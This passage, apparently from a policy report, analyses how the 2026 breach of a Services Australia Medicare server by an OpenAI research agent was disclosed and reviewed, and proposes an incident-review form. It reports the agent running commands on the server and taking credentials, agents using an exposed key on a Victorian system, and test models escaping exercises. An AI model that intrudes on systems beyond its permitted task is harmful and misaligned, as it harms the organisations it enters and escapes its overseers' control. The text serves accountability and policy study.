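- 11 September. The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later.
- 15 September. They confirm the weakness, rate the incident "low" in impact, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and take the site offline.
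- 19 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
- 24 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it.
- 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.
- 10 November. The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review but doesn't publish the review.
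- 23 November. A minister releases almost 100 pages of correspondence to parliament.

The server stayed open to attack for 88 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and five more before Services Australia took the site down. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the agency had also failed to notice an intruder on its own server. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

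OpenAI's account also changed. On 10 September it said by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the incident and, in the text reproduced by IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the minister was relying on its first account while Services Australia was still checking its own logs.

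The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that visits by OpenAI's agents to other websites appeared "entirely normal" and had reached only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. It couldn't say how much of the system's information should have been accessible.

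At the October hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. That doesn't fully explain why OpenAI used a public inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled from other outlets' reports.

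OpenAI has since promised to notify victims immediately, even if it has only partial information. It told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, which suggests the 29-day delay was avoidable. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

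Anthropic told the same hearing that its own search of transcripts had found no similar access to Australian government systems. No Australian official had a duty to check this finding. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Who had a claim to review the breach

Several bodies could reasonably have investigated, but each would have seen a different part of the case:

- OpenAI had the records of the run and knew how it had trained the model. It had no access to the government's server logs.
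- Services Australia had those logs, but it had also built or maintained the weak website.
- The Australian Signals Directorate could examine the server and advise on the attack. It had to ask OpenAI for an explanation of what the model was doing.
- The Australian Federal Police could investigate a crime. They told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported one, according to HeadTopics.
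- The parliamentary committee could question OpenAI in public, though Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon.
- The national audit office could examine how Services Australia had managed the site. It has no authority over OpenAI.
- The Cyber Incident Review Board, which Australia created by law in 2024, could review serious cyber incidents independently, require some organisations to provide information, and call on a panel of experts. It was an obvious candidate for a new kind of attack, but it does not seem to have taken the case.

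The government gave the rapid review to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department worked with five other bodies, including the Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These bodies knew the case well and could work quickly. But Services Australia, which had the vulnerable server, helped review the response to its own breach, and several of the others had taken part in that response.

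The investigation was meant to cover why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but the public still doesn't know the answer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Marles said the unpublished report made clear that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were "among the best in the world", and that Albanese suggested the report was withheld for national security reasons. The report may well contain details that would help an attacker, but the government could publish a redacted version. Until it does, Marles' praise is hard to assess.

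Another reason not to leave the review to the victim is that a government agency can be as reluctant as a developer to have its failures made public. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without both sides' consent. He may only have wanted time to secure the site.

The recommendations are mostly sensible. They include considering mandatory reporting with deadlines, protecting developers that promptly disclose near misses, and clarifying when agencies must escalate an incident. Ministers also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would test models independently. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified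 to do this work would come from.

If the bill passes, reviewers of a future incident could examine whether the regulator did its job. Australia had no such regulator at the time of the 2026 breach, so reviewers of that incident could examine only whether it should have had one.

### Faults that several developers share

Private contractors make responsibility harder to trace. Irregular, for example, built the misconfigured exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems. Google had a similar problem in May 2026, when its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic has since found one of its own from January.

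If a single contractor, such as Irregular, built tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta from the same template, one wrong setting could let all three companies' models out of the tests. Each developer would see only its own runs and might blame its own model or staff. The organisations that the models entered would see an unexplained intruder. Only the contractor would know that the cases had a common cause, and it could lose clients by telling everyone.

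None of the bodies in the table of powers has a clear duty to examine such a contractor. The EU AI Office might notice the connection if two developers named the same firm in their reports. California's short reports could leave the contractor out.

A reviewer who looks only at one country's incidents would miss much of the pattern. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Each national authority can examine the cases in its own country, but probably only OpenAI has the full list.

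It would help to have a modest rule that requires developers to name every outside firm involved in an incident, and contractors to warn all their clients within a few days of finding a faulty setting. The warning could describe the setting without revealing whose model had escaped, which would help answer contractors' objection that their work is confidential.

### Silicon Valley Bank's two supervisors

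Banking has clearer lines of responsibility, but a bank can also have more than one supervisor. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The Federal Reserve and California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation had both supervised it. Four official reviews followed within seven months.

| Review | Main finding on supervision | What it could not settle |
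|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, April 2023 | Examiners didn't appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and didn't force it to fix problems quickly enough | How well California had done its job; the Federal Reserve was also reviewing itself |
| GAO, April 2023 | Regulators had identified problems but not escalated them in time | Most questions of detail, since this was a preliminary review seven weeks after the failure; GAO doesn't oversee state regulators |
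| California's department, May 2023 | Regulators hadn't made sure the bank fixed known problems promptly | Decisions inside the Federal Reserve; the department was also reviewing itself |
| Federal Reserve's inspector general, September 2023 | Supervision hadn't kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity | California's performance, which was outside the inspector general's authority |

The reviews broadly agree, which makes their shared conclusions more credible. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had noticed problems, and 31 of their warnings were still open when the bank failed. But none of the four reviewers was assigned to judge the federal and state supervisors together. If federal examiners had eased off because they expected the state to press the bank, or the other way round, each reviewer would have had only half the evidence.

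The First Republic review had the same limit. California's department closed that bank too, but FDIC OIG described the contractor's task as evaluating only the FDIC's supervision. A weakness in how California worked with federal examiners could therefore have contributed to both failures without either inspector general examining it.

AI supervision is more fragmented than bank supervision was in this case. The two bank supervisors could examine the same institution's books and had a clear duty to do so. In the Medicare case, the people who could examine the server and the people who could examine the model were on different continents and worked for organisations with different interests.

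### A cause-and-supervision report, field by field

A standard form would make such gaps easier to see. It would list an incident's causes alongside each body's duties, and reviewers would leave a field blank if they didn't know the answer.

Each cause also needs a confidence rating. On a reasonable scale, confidence is "high" if independent records agree on the cause or an experiment has confirmed it, "medium" if only one party's account supports it, and "low" if it is inferred. The form below uses what was public about the Medicare case by the start of December 2026.

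| Field | What the reviewer records | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, when and to whom | On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent ran commands on a Services Australia server and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| Evidence held | Each record and who has it | OpenAI has the records of the run, Services Australia has server logs, and parliament has testimony and correspondence |
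| Evidence missing | What outsiders still need | The full transcript and the findings of the rapid review |
| State of the model | Whether investigators can still run it | |
| Cause: the server | The condition and the confidence in it | The server accepted commands from the public without a password. High: the agency confirmed OpenAI's account |
| Cause: the training set-up | The condition and the confidence in it | The agent had live internet access and lacked some of the safeguards on public models. Medium: this depends on OpenAI's statement |
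| Cause: the model | Why it broke in when it couldn't find the answer | |
| Decision | Who approved live internet access, and what they knew | |
| Duties by body | What each had to do at the time | Services Australia had to secure the site and respond to reports. No Australian body had to inspect OpenAI's models |
| Warnings to Services Australia | What it heard beforehand | Government advice in May 2026 about AI and old systems, and an earlier audit of how it managed cyber incidents |
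| Warnings to OpenAI | What it knew before 19 June | |
| Action taken | Immediate fixes | Services Australia took the site offline. OpenAI blocked live internet access in these research environments and expanded its monitoring |
| Powers lacking | What nobody could require | Prompt notice from OpenAI, or independent tests of the model beforehand |
| Recommendation: reporting | Action, owner and date | Consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. Owner: the government. Date: |
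| Recommendation: criminal law | Action, owner and date | Consider an offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Owner: the Attorney-General's Department. Date: |

Apart from the missing dates, OpenAI is best placed to fill every blank. The public record explains how the agent got in much better than why it tried, or why OpenAI let an experimental agent use the live internet. A government review that examined only the server would produce useful advice about websites but little about how to prevent another agent from attacking one.

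The fields on warnings need some care, because general advice is weaker evidence of neglect than a warning about this particular server would be. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, advice to all Australian government bodies, said that frontier AI increased the danger from known weaknesses and old systems. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported on it in late May. The Medicare site was one of those old systems, but an agency as large as Services Australia could hardly have fixed everything in the three weeks or so before the breach.

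Services Australia had agreed to ten recommendations from the Australian National Audit Office on managing cyber incidents. A proper review would check which ones Services Australia had carried out by June, and whether any of them would have helped it notice the agent.

### A lead reviewer, a joint review or a review of the gaps

With a lead reviewer, one body writes the whole report and the others must give it their evidence. This would have suited the Medicare case, because a single author could have compared OpenAI's email with the server logs and noticed that the company's account had changed.

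The best objection is that the body that knows most about an incident was often involved in it, while a more distant one may lack the authority to get the evidence. Australia could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the review to its auditor or its Cyber Incident Review Board. But it could not compel a Californian agency to cooperate, and it might struggle to enforce an order against a developer whose staff and records are mostly abroad.

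A joint review can examine how supervisors worked with one another. The best example is the review of Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. When it collapsed in September 2008, the deposit insurance fund lost nothing, so the law didn't require a material loss review, but the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC investigated together. They found that the bank's main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had resisted the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank more closely, and that an agreement between the agencies made it hard for the FDIC to insist. Separate reviews could easily have given conflicting accounts of that dispute. The agencies changed the agreement in 2010.

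The joint report took about a year and a half, and several authors can take a long time to agree or settle on vague conclusions. Agreement would be harder across borders, because a country may not want to share evidence about its own weak systems. Reviewers could partly address these problems by setting a deadline and letting any member publish a dissent.

A review of gaps in authority covers cases where nobody had a duty. Reviewers examine what duty was missing, who could have carried it out, and how much difference that would have made. Australia's rapid review seems to have done some of this, since its recommendations led to plans for reporting rules and a regulator.

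Hindsight is the obvious danger, because after any failure reviewers can think of a power that might have prevented it, and agencies usually welcome more powers. Blaming a gap in the law can also excuse people who neglected their existing duties. Services Australia, for example, did not need a new AI law to secure its own server.

Reviewers can guard against this by estimating what each proposed duty would have changed. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have brought OpenAI's notice forward from 10 September to about 15 August, and the server would have been closed up to 26 days sooner. Live monitoring that caught the agent in June could have saved most of the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Checking the public inbox around the clock would have saved Services Australia about a day and a half.
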